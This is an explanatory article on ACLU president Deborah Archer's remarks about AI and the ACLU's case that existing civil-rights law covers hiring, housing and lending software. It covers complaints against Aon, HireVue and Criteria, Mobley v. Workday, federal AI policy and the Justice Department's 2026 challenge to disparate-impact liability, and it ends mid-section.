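# Deborah N. Archer and the ACLU on AI, surveillance and civil rights

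## Deborah Archer, her office and her statements on technology

Deborah N. Archer is an American civil-rights lawyer and law professor who has been president of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) since February 2021. The ACLU, founded in 1920, litigates, lobbies and campaigns over constitutional rights through a national office and affiliates in all fifty states. During her presidency the organisation has worked on automated decision systems, meaning software that scores, ranks or selects people, or recommends a decision about them, whether or not it uses machine learning. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, landlords use them to screen tenants, and police forces use them to search for faces. The ACLU's central legal claim is that civil-rights law already covers these decisions. Archer has made this claim briefly in her own words, while the organisation's staff have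 provided the detailed argument.

### Career

Archer grew up in Connecticut, the daughter of Jamaican immigrants and the first in her family to graduate from college. When she was about ten, her parents moved the family from Hartford to the suburb of Windsor, where they were one of three Black households. One morning they woke to find "KKK" sprayed on the house and the car, and Archer went to live with her grandparents for a while. In the City Club of Cleveland's *2026 Law Day* (2026), she said her interest in why so many systems keep people out began with this experience.

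After Yale Law School, Archer clerked for a federal judge in Hartford. In the late 1990s she held a fellowship in the ACLU's national legal department, whose fellows worked on every subject it handled. She then joined the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organisation. Salzburg Global's *Deborah Archer*, a career summary, lists voting rights, employment discrimination, educational equity and school desegregation as her fields of litigation. She has also chaired New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which oversees the police. She now teaches at New York University School of Law and wrote *Dividing Lines*, a book on transport and racial inequality.

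Archer stayed involved with the ACLU, taking cases for it as an outside lawyer and joining the board of its New York affiliate, then the national board. On 1 February 2021, Axios' *ACLU elects its first Black woman as president* (2021) reported her election as president. She succeeded Susan Herman, a law professor who had held the post for twelve years.

### What the president does

The ACLU's president is not its chief executive. In *Meeting the Moment*, an interview that NYU Law posted in September 2021, Carmichael recorded Archer and Herman discussing the job. Archer explained that the president is responsible for the board and the executive director for the staff. The board has a representative from every state affiliate and other members from around the country. It oversees the ACLU's finances, as boards usually do, and also decides the organisation's positions, including any on the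 filibuster or reparations. The president leads that work and speaks for the ACLU in public. The executive director, who was Anthony Romero when Archer took office, runs the organisation from day to day.

A lawsuit or filing by the ACLU therefore cannot be attributed to Archer without more evidence. The ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), a letter to Vice President Kamala Harris dated 3 August 2023, is easy to misattribute, for example, because Archer's name appears in the margin of its pages, below Romero's. But Deirdre Schifeling, the national political director, signed it, and the contacts for questions are two staff members, Olga Akselrod and Cody Venzke. The letter shows what the ACLU wanted from the White House, but not that Archer wrote or edited any of it.

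As chair, Archer can fairly take credit or blame for leading the board that sets the ACLU's direction, but the board is large and she is not its only voice. She often says "we" when she tells audiences that the ACLU is challenging some use of technology. She is then speaking for an organisation with hundreds of lawyers and describing its work, not just her own.

### Statements on technology, 2021 to 2026

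Archer's recorded remarks on AI are few and mostly short, and several of them are items in longer lists.

Eight days after the news of Archer's election, the ACLU launched a racial-justice programme called Systemic Equality. In the launch statement (ACLU, 2021), it made seven requests to the Biden administration and Congress, including student debt forgiveness, basic banking at post offices and legislation on reparations. None of the seven concerned AI, but in the part on legal strategy the ACLU promised that its litigators would "seek to end algorithmic bias and promote equity in artificial intelligence". Archer, in her own contribution to the statement, called for confronting economic, social and government policies that promote inequality, but did not mention technology.

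In May 2021, Archer discussed the Systemic Equality agenda in a livestreamed conversation with the director of the ACLU's Connecticut affiliate. In the transcript (ACLU of Connecticut, 2021), she sorts the agenda into groups and lists "ending algorithmic bias and discrimination" under access to the things people need to thrive, along with fair housing and the obstacles facing people coming out of prison. She did not elaborate on algorithmic bias. The conversation with Herman includes a similar long list of the ACLU's current fights, including voting, immigration and reproductive rights. Two entries are about technology: "challenging discriminatory uses of artificial intelligence", and extending the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches and seizures, to "high-tech government surveillance".

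Archer's talks at technology conferences were not always billed as talks about technology. At Web Summit in November 2022 she shared a question-and-answer session with the activist Siyabulela Mandela. The organisers' guide to the day, *Don't miss these speakers on Day 3 of Web Summit* (ciaran, 2022), listed human rights and racial justice as the pair's topics, and the dangers of AI as the topic of a separate session with Noam Chomsky and Gary Marcus. SXSW London's *Civil Liberties in During Turbulent Times* (2025) described her June 2025 talk as one on the balance between freedom and national security.

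Archer made her clearest statement on the law at Vanderbilt University on 22 October 2024, when a law student asked what restrictions on speech are appropriate, particularly on social media. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Dialogue Vanderbilt hosts ACLU President Deborah Archer for First Amendment rights discussion* (2024), she said it was difficult to weigh the rights of private companies against people's privacy, and then turned to AI. She said AI "is not evolving in a civil liberty-free space" and that the laws that protect people elsewhere "apply in the context of AI", which is the ACLU's central claim. In the student paper's account, she named no statute or AI system and did not address the harder question of how someone would prove a violation.

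Archer made her fullest remarks on technology on 10 July 2025, at the ACLU's first summit on AI and civil rights. The ACLU's *Summit Wrap-Up* (2025) lists her among sixteen speakers. She sat on a panel about the role social-justice organisations should play in governing AI, alongside Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Dhar said that innovation needs an architecture to support and govern it. Broadband Breakfast's *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (2025) quotes Archer's answer, which was to "bring community in the loop". The phrase echoes "human in the loop", the engineers' term for a person who checks a machine's output, but Archer wanted people involved earlier. She said that those with most to lose should take part in the design, and "not just at the end, as testers of this technology". She recommended participatory design, community advisory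 boards, and money for community groups that want to shape how AI develops.

She illustrated the point with a story she had heard about a foundation. People kept approaching it with plans for AI tools to help poor families budget, but the families did not need them. In Archer's telling, the reply was "I am a budget ninja". The families wanted help stretching their food benefits and a tool that would get their children reading earlier and more often.

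Ijeoma Mbamalu, the ACLU's chief technology officer, moderated the panel. In an account of the day, Mbamalu quotes Archer as saying that wanting diverse people in the room is not enough unless they also have "the education, the resources, the opportunities, and the networks" to do the work.

Much of the press coverage of the summit drew on people other than Archer. In *AI poses threats of discrimination and violations of civil liberties, ACLU says*, Gross quoted four ACLU staff members on hiring software, wrongful arrests and federal legislation, but did not quote Archer. The staff members, who work on the cases and the bills, were making the organisation's arguments.

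In 2026 Archer has added little to her earlier statements on technology. At the City Club of Cleveland on 1 May, she spent most of an hour on birthright citizenship, voting rights and the Trump administration, and AI came up twice. She said that the ACLU has "a growing AI practice", which studies the effect of technology on every right the organisation defends, and she asked technical people in the audience to help it understand how AI works. ACLU of Arkansas' *Register for "An Evening with Deborah Archer"* listed racial inequality, civil liberties and building fairer communities as the topics for her October visit to Little Rock. The ACLU has also organised a second AI summit, but the list of speakers in its *Civil Rights in the Digital Age* (2026) does not include Archer.

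### Roads, rules and segregation

Archer has developed her thinking about discrimination most fully in her work on transport. She summarised it in an October 2025 lecture at Georgetown University, reported in Georgetown Law's *ACLU and NYU Law’s Deborah N. Archer Draws Connections Between Transportation Infrastructure* (2025). In the 1950s and 1960s, civil-rights victories struck down laws that had kept Black families out of white neighbourhoods. In the same years, she argued, officials were planning roads that had some of the same effect. A road looks like a neutral public good, but it also determines who can reach a job or a school, and it lasts for decades.

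She gave three cases. In Birmingham, Alabama, the highway followed the old racial zoning boundary and made it a physical barrier. Atlanta laid out one-way streets that made it hard to drive from Black areas into white ones. Outside Dayton, Ohio, the suburb of Beavercreek would not build stops for buses from the city, so workers and shoppers bound for its mall had to walk the last two miles. Half the route had no pavement, and about a mile was a highway overpass.

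The cases differ in ways that matter legally. Archer presents the Atlanta streets as a deliberate attempt to keep Black residents out, and a highway that follows a racial boundary so exactly invites the same suspicion. The motive for refusing to build bus stops is harder to establish, because a suburb could cite cost or traffic, and it would be hard to prove in court that those reasons were false. In the Connecticut conversation, Archer argued that searching for a culprit is the wrong test. For harms like these, she said, it is difficult and perhaps impossible to find a single person responsible and to show racial hostility: "But it's still racism." She considers tools that address only the bad behaviour of individuals inadequate to the problem.

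She had seen a milder version of this inside the ACLU. Under Herman, she advised the affiliates on recruitment and found that they preferred candidates with ACLU experience and connections. Because the organisation had not been diverse, this preference reproduced the makeup of its existing staff, even without any ill intent.

In her Georgetown lecture, Archer talked about roads and buses but did not extend her argument to software. In a conversation in Connecticut, she mentioned highways and algorithmic bias several minutes apart, without comparing them.

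### What participation would add

A right to sue is most useful to people who know they have been injured and suspect the cause. People affected by automated decision systems often lack that knowledge. In its 2023 letter, the ACLU complained that rejected tenants may have no practical way to learn that a screening algorithm discriminated against them. People who take part in designing a system can raise doubts before an injury occurs and without proof.

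Participation also reveals failures that the law ignores. The budgeting tool in Archer's story was not what poor families needed, but it broke no rule and discriminated against nobody, so no court would have stopped it. The story is second-hand, and the foundation is unnamed. It is plausible evidence that asking people produces useful information, but Archer's reported remarks include no example in which asking changed what anyone built.

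That gap leads to the objection that consultation changes little without a power to refuse. A company can convene an advisory board, hear its members object to a hiring test, sell the test anyway, and then cite the board as proof of its good faith. Archer's proposal partly answers this objection. She wants people involved at the design stage, when changes are still easier to make, and she wants them to have money, since unpaid volunteers can't compete with a vendor's engineers. (A vendor is the company that makes or sells a system, not the employer, landlord or police force that uses it.) But taking money from developers may make people dependent on those developers, and in the published accounts of the summit Archer did not ask for a veto.

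The 2023 letter went further on this point by calling for consultation with affected communities alongside audits. It also said that systems with a particularly high risk of discrimination "should not be adopted or should be terminated if already deployed". The ACLU therefore wanted someone to have the power to reject or shut down a system, but under the letter's proposal, federal agencies would set the standards for doing so and communities would still only advise.

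It is also unclear who the community is. Residents of a city neighbourhood can elect a spokesperson, but applicants rejected by a national retailer's hiring software live all over the country, do not know one another and may not know that software was involved. Archer said in Cleveland that communities know what they need and that lawyers should not "helicopter in" to tell them. That is probably good advice for a lawyer working with a tenants' group, but it is harder to apply to several hundred thousand job applicants.

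### The legal terms

Archer distinguishes civil liberties from civil rights. Civil liberties, she told Herman, are protections against government action, such as free speech, privacy and due process. Civil rights are about equal treatment and equal access, for instance in education or housing. She sees a civil-rights issue if a school discriminates against a pupil because of religion, and a civil-liberties issue if the government limits the practice of that religion. By this distinction, software that unfairly rejects Black tenants raises a civil-rights issue, and police surveillance of a whole city raises a civil-liberties issue. Face recognition can raise both when a police search leads to the arrest of the wrong person and such errors mostly affect Black people.

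Discrimination law has two main theories. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. An employer who tells a software vendor to mark down women has committed it, even though the software does the marking. Many systems have no field for race or sex, but the ACLU argues in its letter that they can still discriminate through proxies, which are other facts about a person that correlate with the trait. In such a case there may be no decision to treat anyone worse, or none that a claimant could prove.

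Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, and it requires no proof of intent. Gross reports an example that ReNika Moore, who directs the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, gave at the 2025 summit. After Hurricane Katrina, a program for distributing rebuilding money awarded more for homes in mostly white postcodes than for identical homes in mostly Black ones. The market values in the data may have been correct, but the awards were unequal because the program tied relief to market value.

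A disparate impact case usually has three steps, although the details differ between employment, housing and credit law. Suppose a hiring test passes 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants.

1. **Unequal effect.** The claimant shows the gap, and shows that the test causes it. Here Black applicants pass at half the rate of white applicants.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer may answer that the needs of the job justify the test. A test of lifting strength might survive for warehouse work and fail for a desk job.
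3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to another practice that serves the same purpose with less unequal effects, say a shorter test that predicts performance equally well and passes 50 Black applicants in every 100.

Software makes the first and third steps harder for the claimant. The employer and the vendor have the applicant records and can try other versions of the test, while a rejected applicant usually has only her own result. The ACLU of Oregon, arguing for new federal legislation, notes that claimants need statistics to show the harm and must also show that a better practice exists, while companies may withhold their algorithms as trade secrets. Some civil-rights statutes do not let private individuals bring such a claim.

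Archer's advisory boards might do more here than the objection allows, though she has not made this argument. If a board warned a vendor about an unequal effect, proposed a fairer version and received a written refusal, a later claimant who obtained that record would have a good start on the third step.

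## The ACLU's case that civil-rights law already covers hiring, housing and lending software

The ACLU's argument starts from four statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects disabled workers and applicants. The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and advertising of homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans. All four regulate decisions, such as refusing to hire or to lend, and make no exception for decisions made with software. On this reading, an employer that uses a purchased personality test to reject applicants has the same duties as one whose managers read every application.

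The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment statutes, once took a similar view. The EEOC's *The ADA and AI* (2022) explained how existing ADA requirements may apply to hiring software. By March 2025, HR Dive reported, the agency had withdrawn its documents on AI and discrimination, although the statutes had not changed. It is therefore easier to argue that civil-rights law covers such software than to prove that the law has been violated.

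### Unequal results without a racial input

The developer of a hiring model typically starts with records of past applicants and an outcome the employer cares about, such as who got the job or who earned good reviews. The developer adjusts the model until its scores match that outcome as closely as possible, then uses it to score new applicants. If recruiters used to pass over people from certain neighbourhoods, giving those postcodes a low weight will improve the match. Deleting the race field won't remove that weight, because postcode carries some of the same information.

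Akselrod (2021) argued for the ACLU, in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Deepen Racial and Economic Inequities*, that bias may be in the training data or in the outcome that developers choose for a system to predict. Her housing example was tenant screening based on eviction and criminal records, which are full of errors and reflect long-standing racial disparities. Correcting the errors would help, but a model built on accurate records would still reproduce the disparities.

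An ordinary CV contains many of these proxies. Derek Mobley, whose lawsuit against the software company Workday is discussed below, listed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year, 1995. A reader could infer his race, sex and approximate age from those details.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an employer's screening tool passes 50% of 1,000 white applicants and 35% of 1,000 Black applicants. Dividing 35 by 50 gives a ratio of 0.70. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of an unequal effect.

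The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, partly because it doesn't account for the number of applicants. With 20 people in each group, the same rates would mean that ten people pass in one group and seven in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the gap is almost seven standard deviations, and courts have often treated two or three as significant. If the claimant also shows that the tool caused the gap, she has completed the first step of a disparate impact case.

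The employer now has to show business necessity. It produces a validation study in which employees with higher scores later received better performance ratings, and the court accepts the study.

At the third step, the claimant's expert presents a version of the tool that ignores gaps in employment history and uses a different cutoff. It passes 46% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.91, and predicts performance as well as the original. If the employer refuses to adopt it, the claimant should win.

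To find this alternative, the expert has to change what goes into the score, so she needs the employer's and the vendor's records. Moving the cutoff alone would not produce it, because a lower cutoff on the same score lets in more of both groups and a higher one lets in fewer. The employer also cannot set a different cutoff for each race, because Congress banned that in 1991.

### The ACLU's complaints about hiring tests

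The ACLU's newest complaint avoids much of this arithmetic. On 6 October 2026, the organisation and its Northern California affiliate asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. The ACLU's announcement (2026) focuses on Emotify, which Criteria markets as a test of "emotional intelligence". Candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. According to the ACLU, this closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions, so Emotify may screen out qualified autistic candidates.

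Under the ADA and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, an employer that has not yet made a conditional job offer may ask whether an applicant can do the work, but may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination. The ACLU contends that Emotify is likely to reveal a disability and so probably counts as a forbidden inquiry or examination. Akselrod called such use "patently unlawful in the early stages of a hiring process". ReNika Moore had made a similar argument at the 2025 summit. Broadband Breakfast reported that she described a neurodiverse client who faced questions like those in autism assessments. The ACLU also argues that Emotify is likely to exclude qualified people unfairly.

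The medical-examination argument looks stronger because it does not depend on pass rates. It also applies even if the test has been validated as job-related, since an employer may not give a medical examination before a job offer, however well it predicts performance. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a company had given its employees a medical examination when it used a psychological test, the MMPI, to choose managers. But the MMPI was designed partly to reveal mental illness, whereas Criteria sells Emotify as a measure of a workplace skill. The California department would have to decide how much Emotify's resemblance to a diagnostic test matters.

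The complaint also raises concerns about Criteria's cognitive and personality tests and its AI tools for video interviews and proctoring. The ACLU alleges that the AI tools can perform worse for disabled applicants, people with accents, and Black, Latine and Indigenous speakers.

In an earlier dispute, the ACLU filed EEOC charges against an employer and Aon, a consulting company that says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year, on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant. It then submitted a *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The ACLU alleged that Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, measures traits that are close proxies for autism, depression and anxiety, and that Aon's video-interview tool is built on that test. It also alleged that Aon's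 cognitive game, gridChallenge, has racial disparities. Aon had advertised its products as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact". By challenging the advertising, the ACLU could pursue the vendor without first proving that a vendor counts as an employer. An Aon spokesperson told Legal Dive that the company intends the tools to be fair to everyone.

The third complaint concerns D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who had worked several seasons for the software company Intuit and applied for promotion in 2024. She was interviewed on a video platform made by HireVue. Intuit turned her down, and its feedback included advice to "practice active listening". Public Justice, the ACLU, its Colorado affiliate and a private law firm filed the complaint with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology*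 (2025) sets out the allegations, including that HireVue's speech recognition works worse for deaf and non-white speakers.

HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If HireVue is right, the claim about biased scoring is much weaker. But D.K. also alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and that claim doesn't depend on whether AI scored her.

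Neither the Aon nor the HireVue complaint has produced a known ruling or settlement. The EEOC has also become a less promising place for such complaints. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency closed its investigations of charges that alleged only disparate impact and sent those claimants letters allowing them to sue. That group doesn't include charges that also make another claim, such as a refused accommodation.

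### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's liability

The ACLU is not a party to Mobley v. Workday, the leading case on whether a vendor can be liable. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

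Workday's main defence was that it sells software and does not employ the applicants. Judge Rita Lin rejected that defence at the pleading stage, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The employment statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, and Lin found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes a human agent from an automated one.

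She tested the point with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately builds a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew, so if the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable.

Lin limited agency to software that takes part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it screens applicants but does not find them. The California Civil Rights Department's *Automated Decision System Regulations Proposed Text* (2024) proposed counting paid screening by software as the work of an employment agency under state law. Lin also dismissed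 the intentional-discrimination claims, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

The case has since grown. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the legal standard at that stage was low. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran its screening from its California headquarters. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stressed that, under the same ruling, an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law even if the employer is not. Lin also allowed a claim that the software infers disability from proxies such as gaps in employment. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias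 case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quoted Workday's denial: "Our technology looks only at job qualifications".

The plaintiffs asked for class certification in September 2026. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes, according to a report by Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026).

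Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the factual arguments in Workday's November reply. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. Customers switch those features on and configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at the nearly 500 that had not.

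If that comparison is accurate, it weakens an inference behind the case. Lin reasoned in 2024 that Workday was the common denominator in Mobley's many rejections, but Workday's screening cannot explain rejections by employers that never turned it on. The comparison is not a controlled test, though. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer, so similar stories from both groups of employers could hide a real difference in pass rates. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and could not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Lin has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone, and she will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

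Experimental evidence weakens the argument that recruiters make the decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The participants were volunteers, not recruiters filling a vacancy, but the result suggests that having a person make the final choice may not remove a vendor's influence.

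### Housing, advertising and lending

The same question about vendors arose in housing in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, to which the ACLU was not a party. Two Black renters with housing vouchers challenged SafeRent's tenant-screening score, alleging that it relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which guaranteed much of the rent. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the Fair Housing Act claim against SafeRent proceed even though landlords made the final choice of tenants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory. The company agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless outside experts validated the score.

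The same company, under its earlier name of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, was also sued in Connecticut over its criminal-records filter. After a trial, a judge ruled in 2023 that it was not liable under the Fair Housing Act, and the case went to appeal. The landlord in that case had chosen which kinds of record would count, whereas SafeRent had devised the Massachusetts score itself. A vendor is harder to hold responsible for a rule that its customer wrote, which resembles the distinction Lin drew between a spreadsheet and a screening tool.

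In 2023 the ACLU sent federal agencies a comment on tenant screening. That year it also helped bring a suit in Illinois, *Legal Aid Chicago v. Hunter Properties*, which alleges that a landlord's use of eviction records discriminates against Black renters.

The ACLU has done more in court on advertising. In 2019 it represented some of the claimants in a settlement under which Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. It later supported other people's cases as a friend of the court. Appeal courts revived claims over targeted adverts for housing and insurance in *Vargas v. Facebook* and *Liapes v. Facebook*, both decided in 2023. Another appeal court ruled in 2025 that the plaintiff in *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management*, a case about housing adverts aimed at younger people, had no standing to sue. None of these courts found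 that discrimination had occurred.

On lending, the ACLU has mostly made policy arguments. In 2021 it joined more than two dozen groups in asking the Biden administration to put civil rights at the centre of its AI policy, and Akselrod wrote that AI tools had overcharged borrowers of colour by millions. In 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that its underwriting models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The ACLU was not a party, and no court ruled on the merits.

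### Whether software is less biased than people

Vendors often defend their products as less biased than the people they replace. Aon, for example, has told employers that interviewers are biased and that its tests are objective. The first claim is well supported. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to some of the largest American companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points.

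Software does not clearly do better than human employers. An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), had five language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomised names and qualifications. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than comparable candidates. At a plausible cutoff, the differences would change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. These figures are not directly comparable with those for human employers, because that experiment measured replies from real employers and this one measured scores from general-purpose models. They do suggest that automation can change which groups are disadvantaged, as well as the size of the disadvantage.

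The evidence on mortgages is also mixed. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest than white borrowers of equal risk. Online lenders had about the same gap as traditional lenders on one large class of loans, and a smaller gap on some government-insured loans. For those loans, at least, the findings don't fit Akselrod's broader statement that AI has worsened discrimination.

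Showing that a hiring tool is fairer than a recruiter is not a complete legal defence, because a still fairer version of the tool may exist. The comparison with recruiters matters if a claimant proposes going back to human screening as the alternative, because she would then have to show that the recruiters' results were less unequal.

An audit might supply that evidence, but Sellers reports Stanford research which found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit in aggregate while systematically screening out Black applicants. This could happen, for example, if a tool favoured Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejected them for office jobs, so that the pooled pass rates looked equal.

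### What applicants can find out

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected loan applicant to the lender's specific reasons, but Title VII gives a rejected job applicant no such right. Even employers may struggle to learn how a hiring tool works. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues' *Our Tech, Our Future* that vendors are unlikely to reveal many proprietary details, and she advises employers to test the tools on their own data.

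Under rules that California strengthened in October 2025, employers need a justification such as business necessity for automated systems that discriminate, according to DCI Consulting's *2025 California FEHA Amendments Summary* (2026). Since 2023, New York City has required employers to audit automated hiring tools and notify candidates before using them. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers in the city and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

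## Federal AI policy and the opposing view of discrimination law

In July 2021, the ACLU and its allies asked the Biden administration to put civil rights at the centre of AI policy. Yu, Rieke and Duarte published the groups' letter to the White House science office in *Proposals for the Biden Administration to Address Technology's Role in Discrimination*. The government had just formed a task force to plan shared resources for AI research, and the groups said none of its members had focused on algorithmic bias, civil rights or accountability. They also objected that Trump-era guidance telling agencies to encourage AI was still in force. Akselrod, the letter's contact at the ACLU, wrote that the administration had "overlooked necessary civil rights and civil liberties perspectives".

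In August, Moore (2021) compared software to highways in the Washington Post, a comparison Archer does not make in her recorded remarks. Moore wrote that people could organise against a highway because they could see it destroying neighbourhoods, whereas algorithmic bias is invisible and hard to describe. She wanted civil-rights groups, scholars and affected communities to have "a seat at the table". In November the ACLU and other groups asked the government to put people with civil-rights experience on its new national AI advisory committee. The committee's first members, appointed in 2022, included Janet Haven, whose research institute had signed the July letter.

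### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The administration's fullest response was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under its five principles, people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, and data privacy. They should also be told when an automated system is in use, get an explanation of its results, and have the option of dealing with a person instead.

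The office defined algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavour people because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. That definition covers disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. Developers were to check for proxies and test for disparities before and after release. As EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022) noted, they were also to assess equity while designing a system. (EPIC is the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.)

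On safety, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy called for consultation with diverse communities and accepted that a system might be withdrawn or never deployed as a result. This consultation resembles the early involvement Archer asked for in 2025, but the developer would still make the decision.

Congress had not enacted the Blueprint, no agency had adopted it as a regulation, and the office stated in the document that it was non-binding and not government policy. A rejected tenant could therefore cite it in a letter of complaint but could not sue under it. In the ACLU's response, Moore commended the administration but asked for enforcement and regulation to put the rights into effect. She also wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs" for police or national security, where mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

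### Binding rules for federal agencies

In June 2023, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence* proposed that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies operate, require agencies to follow the principles. By September, more than 60 organisations were making a similar demand, according to Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023).

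They got much of what they wanted in March 2024, when the Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on the government's own use of AI, as President Biden's October 2023 executive order had directed. Agencies using AI that affects people's rights had to test it, assess its effect on equity, reduce any algorithmic discrimination and consult affected communities. They also had to notify people harmed by a decision and offer human review. An agency that could not comply by December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The memorandum exempted national security systems, one of the exceptions Moore had opposed, and it did not regulate private employers, landlords or lenders.

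President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and in April 2025 OMB replaced the memorandum. The new version still requires testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal for what it calls high-impact AI. It drops the specific duties to assess equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and the duty to notify people of adverse decisions. Federal policy therefore kept more of the Blueprint's ideas about safety than its ideas about discrimination.

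### The constitutional objection

In April 2025, Trump also signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to "eliminate" disparate impact liability in civil-rights enforcement, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026). A month later, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases and cut funding for state agencies that brought similar claims.

The fullest legal defence of this policy is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office (OLC), part of the US Justice Department, gives legal opinions to the executive branch. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, had asked whether her agency's interpretation of Title VII was constitutional, and on 9 June 2026 OLC replied that it was not.

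OLC starts from the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure private employers into doing so. It argues that nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some protected group. If that alone can bring an expensive lawsuit, an employer's safest course is to track its results by race and adjust them until nobody has grounds to sue. The government's threat of liability would then cause discrimination that the government could not lawfully order.

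OLC's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city discarded the results, and people who had studied for the exam lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it had no strong basis for believing it would lose such a suit. In OLC's view, the case shows that even a weak threat of liability can make an employer act on race.

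Congress had amended a section of the Voting Rights Act to cover discriminatory results, but in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Supreme Court held that the section applies only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. OLC wants courts to interpret Title VII in the same way, using unequal effects as evidence of hidden intent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, described this as a call for the Court to "update" *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 decision that first recognised disparate impact. Morenoff (2026) uses the technical term "saving construction", which means an interpretation that narrows a statute so that a court need not strike it down.

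### The hiring example under OLC's test

OLC keeps the three steps of a disparate impact case but changes what each side must prove. The claimant in the hypothetical screening tool case above should win under existing law but would probably lose under OLC's test.

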